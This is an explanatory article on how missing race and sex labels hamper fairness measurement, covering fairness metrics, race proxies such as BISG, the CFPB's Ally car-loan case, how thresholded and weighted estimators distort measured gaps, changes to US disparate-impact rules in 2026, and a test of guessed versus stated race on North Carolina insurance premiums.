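# Missing group labels in algorithmic fairness, and the case for recording them in advance

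## What group labels are and why fairness methods need them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or which tax returns an inspector opens, treat groups of people differently, and of what can reduce the difference where they do. Discrimination law forbids or limits unequal treatment on certain characteristics, among them race, sex, age, disability and religion. Each of these is a protected attribute. A label is the recorded value of a protected attribute for one person, for example "woman" or "Black". (Machine-learning papers also use "label" for the outcome that a model predicts, which is a different thing.)

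Almost every fairness method starts from data that labels each person's group, and most organisations have no such data. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* and found that most bias-reduction methods assume complete demographic information. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) listed six open toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, all of which need group labels or a proxy for them. They also interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies. Nearly every company that gathered its own data had data on age and gender, but few had data on race, except in employment, healthcare and the occasional financial firm.

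### The measures

A disparity is the difference between two groups in an outcome or an error rate, before anyone has judged its cause or its fairness. Take a lender with 1,000 applicants, and suppose for the sake of the arithmetic that somebody knows which of them would repay. (A real lender finds this out only for the loans it makes.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
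| Would repay | 500, of whom 450 approved | 100, of whom 70 approved |
| Would default | 300, of whom 30 approved | 100, of whom 10 approved |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |

Demographic parity is the condition that groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates. With Ŷ = 1 for an approval and G for the group:

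P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

This lender's approval rates for the two groups differ by 20 percentage points, so it fails the condition that they be equal. That doesn't necessarily make the lender unfair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pointed out that a lender could meet the condition by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would fail it, because they would approve 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B.

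Their alternative was equalized odds, which compares like with like by holding the true outcome Y fixed:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, the formula compares true-positive rates, which here are approval rates among people who would repay. For y = 0, it compares false-positive rates, which are approval rates among people who would default. The lender in the table approves future defaulters at the same rate in both groups, but its approval rate for people who would repay is again 20 points lower in group B. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would always pass this test.

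Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate:

min over g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

In this example, accuracy in the worst group is 80%, against 88% for all applicants together. The gap can be far larger. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, which they split into four groups by hair colour and gender. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

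### Where the labels enter

The simplest use of group labels is measurement. Every percentage in the table is calculated within one group. Without the group column, the lender would have only an overall approval rate (56%) and an overall accuracy (88%), and could not compare groups.

Labels matter again in training. An ordinary model minimises its average error, and a group that makes up one per cent of the data hardly moves an average. Sagawa and colleagues used a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

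min over models of [ max over g of the expected loss in group g ]

The method needs the group label of every training example, but not of the people the model is later used on. On its own, it did not improve the hair-colour model, because the network had memorised the training photographs and no group had any training error left to reduce. When the researchers stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%, against 25.0% for an ordinary model stopped equally early, while average accuracy was about three points lower. The gain therefore required both group labels and early stopping. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared several techniques on US census survey data. Without labels, two that reweight or blend training data by group gave exactly the same results as ordinary training in all 560 runs.

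A lender can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this with only the model's score and the person's group, by setting a different cut-off for each group and sometimes adding a little randomness. This requires more labels than training does, because the lender must know each new applicant's group as well as the groups of past applicants. Andrus and colleagues say it is an open question whether anti-discrimination law permits the use of protected attributes in the decision itself.

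The table shows what such an adjustment may cost. If the lender has only its yes-or-no decisions to work from, the least costly way to equalise the odds is to bring group A down to group B's 70%. It would reject, at random, 22.5% of the people it had approved in group A and approve 2.5% of those it had rejected. Accuracy in group A falls from 90% to 77.5%, and nobody in group B gains anything. Critics call this levelling down. Tomar found the same pattern in the census data: adjustment to equalized odds cost 13.3 points of accuracy across the population and 13.3 points in the worst-off combination of race and sex. (On a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight the losses were smaller, 5.7 and 3.2 points.)

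That result is an example of the last use, checking whether an intervention worked. The check needs labels for people whose data was not used in the adjustment, and it needs them in combination, since the race gap and the sex gap can both narrow while results get worse for, say, Black women. Among the cases where a technique narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, Tomar found that 69.9% showed some deterioration when race and sex were combined. That figure overstates the techniques' effect, because pairs of ordinary training runs that differed only in their random seed produced 55.0% by the same criterion.

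### Why leaving the attribute out does not work

When labels are hard to get, removing the protected attribute from the model's inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs redundantly encode the same attribute. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, and Hardt and colleagues rejected it for that reason. A proxy is an input from which one can guess a label. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists names in a CV and a person's browsing history as proxies for gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) separates simple proxies, where one feature carries the information, from complex ones, where several features carry it only in combination. Complex proxies are harder to remove because no single feature stands out as a proxy.

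A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make their initial charging decision from police narratives with race, names and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well one could still guess whether the arrested person was White. They had a language model score 1,445 police reports for racial cues, then fitted statistical models with and without the cues that redaction removes. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen non-White arrestee above a randomly chosen White one in the same county, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.821 for unredacted reports, 0.702 after the redaction the law requires, and 0.627 after places, hair and eye colour were also removed. It was 0.529 using only basic facts that a prosecutor must know anyway, such as the alleged offence.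 A language model is an imperfect stand-in for a prosecutor, but the required redaction plainly leaves a good deal of information about race. The researchers could measure this only because these reports recorded the arrestee's race.

A leak means that decisions could still follow race, not that they do. Deletion can also fail more directly, by removing information the model needed. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race and ethnicity from a model that guides how often women have mammograms, then refitted it on the records of 931,186 women. For Black women screened annually, predicted cancers fell to 61% of the number that occurred. The share of advanced cancers in this group classed as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Overall AUC barely changed, from 0.682 to 0.677, so anyone checking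 only that figure would have missed these drops.

There were also gains. The share of Asian women's advanced cancers in those risk classes rose from 6.1% to 16.7%, and fewer Black women who would never develop the disease became candidates for extra imaging. But the model's purpose is to find cancers, and advanced cancer is much more common among Black women than among Asian women. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports a similar result. Models that omitted race missed more recurrences among minority patients than among White patients, and including race helped. In lending, Smith School of Business' *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* describes a simulation of three legal regimes, in which bans on using gender led to significantly more discrimination and slightly lower profits than allowing its use.

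Removing race from a medical algorithm can be harmless. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* discusses a calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, which used to lower the estimate for Black and Hispanic women by 15–18% with no clear biological basis. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic hypertension and performed equally well. Whether removing race does harm seems to depend on whether better variables can capture whatever race was standing in for, and the only way to tell is to compare results by group.

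One might try to go further and scrub every trace of the group from the model. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, did this to the internal representation, the intermediate numbers from which a model computes its prediction. The argument against it is short. If those numbers have the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions, and the result is demographic parity. But if the true rates π differ between the groups, equal approval rates force mistakes. The error rates e of the two groups must satisfy

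e(A) + e(B) ≥ |π(A) − π(B)|

For the lender above, the two error rates would have to add up to at least 12.5 percentage points, and all of that error could fall on one group.

The researchers first widened the difference between groups by discarding half of the positive cases from the group with the lower positive rate. On a Dutch benchmark dataset, scrubbing then cut the gap in favourable decisions from 0.30 to 0.01, but it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the model's AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Across all seven tasks, the equalized-odds gap grew in four and shrank in three, two of which involved chest X-rays. A milder version, which aligns the groups only among people with the same true outcome, kept the equalized-odds gap on the Dutch data at 0.03 with almost no loss of AUC. Both versions have to compare the groups during training, so even a thorough attempt to make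 a model blind to group membership needs the labels.

### How labels go missing

Group labels are often missing because nobody asked people for them. Andrus and colleagues found that companies tended to avoid collecting the more sensitive categories on a large scale, even where the law allowed it.

The law sometimes restricts the collection of group labels. US rules bar most lenders from collecting an applicant's race or sex, with mortgages as the main exception. EU data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation by default. Explicit consent is one exception, but *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that employers can rarely rely on it, because a job applicant who fears the consequences of refusing has not consented freely.

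Some people also decline to disclose their group. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who withhold their gender when the other sex dominates the field. Existing records may also be incomplete or inconsistent. In the breast cancer data, race was unknown for about 4.6% of annual screenings, and the researchers could not separate Pacific Islander women, who are at higher risk, from other groups. The police reports in the California study contain the race an officer recorded, which may differ from the one the person would have given.

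What matters for measurement is less how many labels are missing than why. Labels are missing at random when the reasons have nothing to do with group or outcome, and missing not at random when they do. (Statisticians divide the subject more finely. They call the first case "missing completely at random" and keep "missing at random" for gaps that other recorded data fully explain.)

The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of its 800 applicants in group A and 40% of its 200 in group B. If a computer fault erased half of all the group labels at random, the lender would keep, on average, 400 labels from group A, 240 of them for approved applicants, and 100 from group B, 40 of them for approved applicants. The approval rates would still be 60% and 40%. The estimated gap between them would be less precise, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way instead of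 8, but it would not be biased in either direction.

Now suppose that everyone in group A states their group, while in group B approved applicants are more likely to answer than rejected ones. Of B's 80 approved applicants, 60 answer, and of its 120 rejected applicants, only 40 do. The lender has 100 labels from group B, as many as after the computer fault. Since 60 of them belong to approved applicants, group B's observed approval rate is 60% and the observed gap has disappeared.

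The bias can also make the gap look larger. Suppose rejected applicants in group B suspect discrimination and want to be counted, so 90 of the 120 answer, while only 40 of the 80 approved applicants do. Group B's observed approval rate is then 31%, and the gap looks like 29 points. Reluctance to answer does less damage when it is more common in one group but doesn't depend on the result. If half of B's approved applicants and half of its rejected applicants answer, the observed rate stays at 40%.

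In the case where the gap vanished, a careful lender would notice that the 100 people who gave no answer had an approval rate of 20%, far below everyone else's. But the lender does not know that all of them belong to group B. As far as the lender can tell, the true gap could be anything from 28 points in favour of group A to 12 points in favour of group B, depending on which group each person belongs to.

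### What can stand in for a full set of labels

Researchers and regulators have tried four kinds of substitute.

- No labels. Some training methods concentrate on whichever examples the model handles worst, in the hope that a disadvantaged group is among them. Wang and colleagues warn that such methods may end up chasing outliers.
- Guessed labels. An analyst infers the group from proxies, as with BISG, a formula that turns a surname and an address into a probability for each racial or ethnic group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that decisions can be independent of the guessed group and still depend on the true one.
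- A few true labels. Some people state their group and the analyst generalises from them to the rest, which is safe only if those who answered resemble those who did not.
- Labels held by a third party. He and colleagues split each volunteered label into two meaningless numbers, one for the employer and one for an independent body, so that the two can jointly compute group rates while neither can read anybody's label. Where the labels sit in a separate dataset that the analyst cannot match person by person, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) offers a way to work out every combination consistent with both datasets and to report the range of disparities they allow.

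## Car loans in the United States: race guessed from names and addresses

US regulators have used guessed labels most prominently in car lending, where lenders rarely have any record of a borrower's race, mainly because the law stops them asking. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules under the Act, known as Regulation B. One of these rules, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex.

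The exceptions include mortgage lenders and many small-business lenders, which must ask applicants their race. Any lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance with the Act, but it must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that the law forbids it to hold an answer or a refusal against them. A car lender could therefore, in principle, collect labels that applicants volunteer, but only to test its compliance.

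The ban mostly affects what is in the lender's files, and therefore what anyone can check afterwards. It does little to hide race from the car dealer who arranges the loan, since the dealer usually meets the customer.

### How the formula works

To check car lenders for discrimination, the CFPB guessed borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. It used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the health researcher Marc Elliott and colleagues had published in 2009 and tested on members of health plans. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the agency's version step by step.

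The method needs two sets of census figures. One is a list of 151,671 surnames, covering about 90% of the population, with the share of people of each name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The other is a count of how many adults from each group live in each small area. Write r for the group, s for the surname and g for the area. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a group, exactly, as

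P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / Σ over all groups r′ of [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′, s) ]

The trouble is the term P(g | r, s), which is, for example, the share of all Black people named Smith who live in one particular area. The surname list is national, so it cannot supply that number. BISG uses the share of all Black people who live in the area instead:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ over all groups r′ of [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

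This step is valid only if surname and address are independent within each racial group. Among Black people, for example, knowing someone's surname must not help predict where they live.

The CFPB's worked example is a person named Smith who lives in California. (In practice the area is much smaller, usually a census block group, but a state makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

| Group | Share of Smiths, P(r given s) | Share of the group living in California, P(g given r) | Product | Probability for this Smith |
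|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |

The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The probability for Black is 1.34 / 8.06, or 16.6%. The surname alone gave 22.2%, and the address lowers it because Black Americans are less likely than members of most other groups to live in California.

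The independence assumption is certainly false to some degree. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives often share a surname and live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) mentions work by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, who avoided the assumption by using joint counts of surname and location from state voter files.

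The CFPB tested the guesses on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. It excluded 12% of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. For the remaining 190,435, it measured the formula's accuracy by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AUC was 0.95 for Black applicants and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Hispanic, White and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, but only 0.68 for American Indian and multiracial applicants.

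Estimating the size of a racial group is harder than sorting people into groups correctly. The probabilities implied that 14,262 of the applicants were Black, 20% more than the actual 11,871. The CFPB says this is probably because census figures describe the whole adult population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately White. Car buyers presumably differ from the general population too, but nobody can measure by how much without records of their race.

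The problem gets worse if the analyst turns the probabilities into definite labels. With a cut-off of 80%, the formula would label 5,210 applicants as Black. Of these, 4,630 were Black, only 39% of the Black applicants in the data. The rule misses Black applicants whose names and addresses are not typical of the group, and they may well differ in income and credit history from those it identifies.

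### The Ally case

Ally was one of the largest car lenders in the country, but it seldom dealt with borrowers directly and instead bought loans from more than 12,000 dealers. For each application it approved, Ally set a minimum interest rate based on the borrower's risk. The dealer could then charge the customer up to 2.5 percentage points more (2 points on longer loans and for borrowers with the weakest credit), and Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. If Ally's rate was 5% and the customer signed at 6.5%, the markup was 1.5 points, or 150 basis points.

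The CFPB and the Department of Justice examined more than 800,000 loans that Ally had bought in the year to March 2012. The loan files contained no information on race, so the agencies used BISG. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) contains the results, all relative to "similarly-situated" non-Hispanic White borrowers:

| Borrowers | Extra markup | Number affected, April 2011 to December 2013 | Average extra interest over the loan |
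|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 29 basis points | about 100,000 | over $300 |
| Hispanic | 20 basis points | about 125,000 | over $200 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 22 basis points | about 10,000 | over $200 |

The order attributed these gaps to Ally's policy of letting dealers set markups and rewarding them for it, and found no legitimate business need for the policy. It also found that Ally had not monitored its markups for discrimination.

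Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty, which the CFPB called the federal government's largest settlement over discrimination in car loans. Ally also had to check its prices every quarter and refund borrowers each year if large enough gaps remained, unless it stopped letting dealers choose the markup. According to Butler (2022), the order has since ended. Similar cases against other car lenders followed between 2014 and 2016.

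Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings in the order, but *American Banker* reported that the company denied the allegations in a public statement. Because the case settled, no trial tested the statistics. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that gaps in car loan rates could reflect differences in default risk or in how well people negotiate. Measuring only the markup accounts for risk, since Ally's own rate already allowed for it, but not for negotiation. The agencies considered other explanations from Ally and rejected them for lack of evidence.

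Critics attacked the proxy immediately. The law firm Goodwin wrote in *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013) that its accuracy "has been widely questioned". Critics also objected that the CFPB accused lenders without explaining how it decided who belonged to which group. The agency's 2014 paper was partly an answer to them, according to Auto Finance News' *CFPB Publishes Methodology For Determining Race*. The dispute continued, and the House Committee on Financial Services issued three critical staff reports between November 2015 and January 2017, the first with "Junk Science" in its title.

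In May 2018, Congress passed and the President signed a joint resolution striking down the CFPB's March 2013 bulletin on car loans made through dealers. The bulletin had warned lenders that the agency would hold them responsible for discriminatory markups. The resolution did not change ECOA or Regulation B, outlaw BISG, or reverse the Ally settlement.

### Two ways to estimate a gap from probabilities

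The most serious technical criticism of BISG was that it exaggerated disparities. Whether it does depends on how the analyst uses the probabilities and on what influences the lender's decisions.

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, each in either group A or group B. The probability of being in group B is 0.8 for 1,000 of them and 0.2 for the other 1,000. Suppose these probabilities are accurate, so the first thousand contains 800 members of B and the second contains 200. An analyst can see the probabilities and the lender's decisions, but not the true groups.

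The thresholded estimator assigns a person to a group when the probability of membership passes a cut-off, leaves out anyone who passes it for neither group, and compares approval rates. The weighted estimator keeps everybody and counts each person partly in one group and partly in the other. If pᵢ is person i's probability of being in group B, and Yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, then

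estimated approval rate of B = Σ pᵢYᵢ / Σ pᵢ

and the rate for A uses 1 − pᵢ in place of pᵢ.

In the first case, approval depends only on race, and the lender approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A, a true gap of 20 points. The first thousand applicants include 320 approvals from B and 120 from A, for a total of 440. The second thousand include 80 from B and 480 from A, for a total of 560. With a cut-off of 0.5, the thresholded estimator counts the whole first thousand as B and the whole second thousand as A, which gives a gap of 56% − 44% = 12 points. The weighted estimate is (0.8 × 440 + 0.2 × 560) / 1,000 = 46.4% for B and 53.6% for A, a gap of 7.2 points.

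Now suppose approval depends only on the proxy and not directly on race, perhaps because the first thousand live in a poorer neighbourhood than the second. The lender approves 40% of the first thousand and 60% of the second. Group B's true approval rate is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, and group A's is 56%, so the true gap is 12 points. The thresholded estimator gives a gap of 20 points, while the weighted estimator gives exactly 12.

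| Approval depends only on | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| The proxy | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |

The same method can therefore produce an estimate that is far too low or far too high, even when the probabilities are perfect, and the analyst may not be able to tell from the data which error applies. When only race mattered, the analyst saw approval rates of 44% and 56% in the two groups of 1,000 applicants. If only the neighbourhood had mattered and the lender had approved 44% in one and 56% in the other, the analyst would have seen the same rates, but the true gap would have been 7.2 points instead of 20. An analyst who is unwilling to assume that only race or only the neighbourhood mattered can only give a range for the gap.

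Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out where the errors come from. With a large sample, the weighted estimator's error for a group u is

estimated rate − true rate = −E[ Cov(1(G = u), Y | Z) ] / P(G = u)

G is the true group, Z is the proxy information, and the covariance measures whether members of group u do better or worse than other people with the same proxy values. When only race affected approval, the covariance for group B was 0.8 × 0.2 × (40% − 60%) = −3.2 points in each group of a thousand. B makes up half of the applicants, so the estimate for B is 6.4 points too high, at 46.4% instead of 40%. If approval rates don't differ by race among people with the same proxy values, the covariance is zero and the weighted estimate is correct. If White applicants do better than their Black neighbours, the weighted estimate understates the gap.

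The thresholded estimator has two sources of error instead of one. Their formula for it simplifies to

estimated rate − true rate = (wrongly included share) × D₁ − (missed share) × D₂

The wrongly included share is the fraction of people labelled as u who are not in u, and D₁ is their approval rate minus that of the people correctly labelled as u. The missed share is the fraction of u's members who do not get the label, and D₂ is their approval rate minus that of the members who do. When approval depended only on race, D₂ was zero, and the wrongly included people made the two groups' rates look closer than they were. When approval depended only on the proxy, D₁ was zero. The members of B whom the estimator missed lived in the better neighbourhood, so leaving them out made group B's approval rate look lower than it was.

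This explains why the CFPB and its critics disagreed. The CFPB had warned that cut-offs could shrink the estimated differences between groups, while the critics had evidence that BISG enlarged them, and either effect is possible.

The weighted estimator can also overstate the gap. In one of Chen and colleagues' invented examples, a lender favours the disadvantaged group at each income level, but that group mostly lives in the poorer of two neighbourhoods. The true gap is 10 points, while the thresholded estimate is 46 and the weighted estimate works out to 18.4.

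### Tests on mortgage records

Chen and colleagues used mortgage applications to find out which error dominates in real lending, because mortgage lenders must record race. Their data covered about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012, each with the applicant's race, the decision and the census tract (an area of a few thousand people). They hid the race column, estimated the approval gaps between White applicants and others, and compared the estimates with the true gaps.

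The researchers used location alone as their proxy for race, rather than BISG, because the public mortgage files omit names. An applicant from a tract whose adults were 86% White and 10% Black got a probability of 0.86 of being White and 0.10 of being Black.

The thresholded estimator got the approval rate of White applicants about right but put the rates of Black and Hispanic applicants too low, so it overstated both gaps. Black and Hispanic applicants who lived in tracts where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere, and the threshold selected people in those tracts. The weighted estimator understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

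The thresholded estimator left out 6.5% of applicants at a cut-off of 0.5 and 63% at 0.9, where the overstatement was also larger. Chen and colleagues nevertheless advise against preferring a low cut-off on this basis. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two errors in opposite directions happened to offset each other, and they might not do so in other data. An analyst without the true labels cannot tell which cut-off is best, and one who wants a particular result has some room to pick a cut-off that produces it.

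The pattern did not hold for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants. The thresholded estimator overstated their gap with White applicants at some cut-offs and understated it at others, while the weighted estimator understated it only slightly. These applicants were more evenly spread across neighbourhoods, and their incomes were closer to those of White applicants.

Two earlier tests on mortgage data did use BISG itself, one by Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane in a 2014 report on the car loan market, and one by Yan Zhang in *Management Science* in 2018. According to Xin and colleagues, both compared analyses that used BISG with the same analyses using self-reported race, and found that BISG tended to overstate the disparities. Chen and colleagues think location explains most or all of this, since BISG relies on addresses too. That seems plausible, but they did not test it with surnames included.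 Later studies have found errors in both directions. Xin and colleagues cite one on loan approvals, which inferred race from images of the applicants and found that this proxy understated disparities.

None of this settles whether the Ally figures were too high, because all these tests concern mortgages, and approvals are not markups. The agencies also put the BISG probabilities straight into their statistical models instead of using a cut-off, so the evidence against cut-offs does not carry over directly. But using the probabilities directly can also give the wrong gap. In the example with 2,000 applicants, a simple regression of approval on the probability correctly gives a gap of 20 points when only race matters. When only the proxy matters, it gives 33 points, although the true gap is 12. If dealers in mostly Black areas charged everyone more, a model of this kind could have overstated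 the racial gap in markups.

One newer correction uses surnames to try to separate the effect of race from that of the neighbourhood. Among people who live in the same area, some have surnames that are much more common in one racial group than in another. If a surname is related to the outcome only through race, differences in outcome between those surnames show the effect of race. McCartan and Fisher report that this method reduced the error by up to 84% when they estimated racial differences in party registration from North Carolina's voter file. The assumption would fail for car loans if, for example, dealers treated people differently because of how their names sounded, regardless of their race.

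### Disparate impact in lending at the end of 2026

In law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Ally order followed this pattern. Ally's markup policy did not mention race, and the agencies objected to its results and to the lack of a business need for it.

The federal government no longer accepts disparate impact as a ground for action under ECOA. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On 22 April 2026, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency in charge of the regulation has taken that position. The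 CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July. The page for the CFPB's *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank* case now opens with a notice about the executive order and the rule.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the wording that supports disparate-impact claims under some other anti-discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. Courts may disagree. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the consumer group that represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. The suit was the second to challenge the rule,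 according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois, have taken the opposite position. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, they say that disparate-impact liability is lawful and that they will keep enforcing it. They argue that a president or an agency cannot rewrite laws that Congress passed. They also recommend collecting data as one way for organisations to make sure their practices are fair.

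New Jersey, which is not among the fourteen, has its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

The CFPB does not list the ban on asking about race among its changes for April 2026. A car lender in a state that still enforces disparate impact may therefore have to answer for racial gaps in its loans while federal rules keep it from recording race, except for a self-test. The rules do require many small-business lenders to ask, but in May 2026 the CFPB removed loan prices and the reasons for denials from the data they must report, so those records will not show whether one group pays more than another for the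 same loan.

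## Car insurance in North Carolina: guessed race compared with stated race

Xin and colleagues tested guessed race on car insurance premiums, whereas the mortgage tests used approvals. They used North Carolina's public voter register, which gives each voter's full name, ZIP code (a US postal district), age, gender and self-reported race. This let them guess every voter's race, run the same regression on the guessed and stated labels, and compare the results.

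### The voters, the premiums and the guesses

The register contains nothing about insurance, so the researchers took premiums from CarInsurance.com, which publishes average monthly prices by ZIP code, age and gender from up to six large insurers. Every price is for the same hypothetical customer, who drives a 2017 Honda Accord and has a clean record, good credit and the minimum liability cover the state requires. They matched each voter to the average price for their ZIP code, age band and gender. The final sample was 1,851,858 licensed drivers aged 18 to 75 in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters.

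The data has no individual premiums, so two voters of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code have the same premium whatever their race. A racial gap can arise only because the groups differ in age, gender or where they live.

To guess race, the researchers used Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which extends BISG by multiplying each group's product by a third number, P(f | r), the share of group r who have the first name f. BIFSG assumes that first name, surname and area are all independent of one another within each racial group, which is a stronger assumption than BISG makes. The researchers assigned each voter to the group with the highest probability.

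| Stated race | Voters | Share of the group guessed correctly | Share of guesses of this group that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91.0% | 86.1% |
| Black | 433,825 | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 56.9% | 66.7% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13.4% | 20.0% |

Overall, 81% of the guesses were right. Xin and colleagues give the last column as the accuracy for each group, which makes the result for Black voters look better than it does when counted by stated race. The formula put 140,072 Black voters, nearly a third, in the White group. An insurer with full addresses could probably guess somewhat more accurately, since these guesses used ZIP codes, which cover much larger areas than the census block groups the CFPB used.

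### How wrong guesses mix the groups

A regression of premiums on race alone compares averages. With White drivers as the baseline, the coefficient for Black drivers is the average Black premium minus the average White premium. If guesses replace the true labels, the coefficient becomes the average premium of drivers guessed to be Black minus the average premium of drivers guessed to be White, and each set includes some drivers from the other group.

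Here is an example with invented numbers. An insurer has 800 White customers, who pay $100 a month on average, and 200 Black customers, who pay $120. The true gap is $20. The formula mistakes 60 of the White customers for Black and 60 of the Black customers for White, so it is right about 88% of people. If the 60 in each case pay what is typical for their true group, the averages are

guessed Black: (140 × $120 + 60 × $100) / 200 = $114

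guessed White: (740 × $100 + 60 × $120) / 800 = $101.50

and the estimated gap is $12.50.

For any number of groups, write β(k) for the true average of group k. The average the analyst sees for guessed group j is

Σ over k of w(j, k) × β(k), where w(j, k) = C(j, k) × n(k) / Σ over m of [ C(j, m) × n(m) ]

Here n(k) is the size of group k, and C(j, k) is the chance that the formula places a member of group k in group j. Together, these chances form the confusion matrix. The weight w(j, k) is the share of people placed in group j who belong to group k.

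High overall accuracy offers little protection against a wrong estimate, because the weights depend on group sizes as well as error rates. The formula in the example misclassified only 7.5% of White customers, but White customers made up 30% of the people it guessed to be Black. Suppose instead that the insurer has 950 White customers and 50 Black ones, with the same average premium for each group as before, and the formula gets 25 of each wrong. Overall accuracy rises to 95%, but half of the people guessed to be Black are White, and the estimated gap falls to about $9.50. Adding more customers would make the estimate more precise without correcting it, and the p-value would not reveal the error.

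Xin and colleagues measured this effect by assigning every voter the average premium of their stated group and then comparing the guessed groups. By stated race, Black drivers' average premium was $2.66 a month higher than White drivers'. Of the people guessed to be Black, 22% were White, which lowered that group's average to $2.08 above the true White average. Of the people guessed to be White, 11% were Black and smaller numbers were from other groups, which raised that group's average by $0.37. The gap between the guessed groups was therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the gap by stated race. The researchers stress the first shift, but the second accounts for about two fifths of the reduction.

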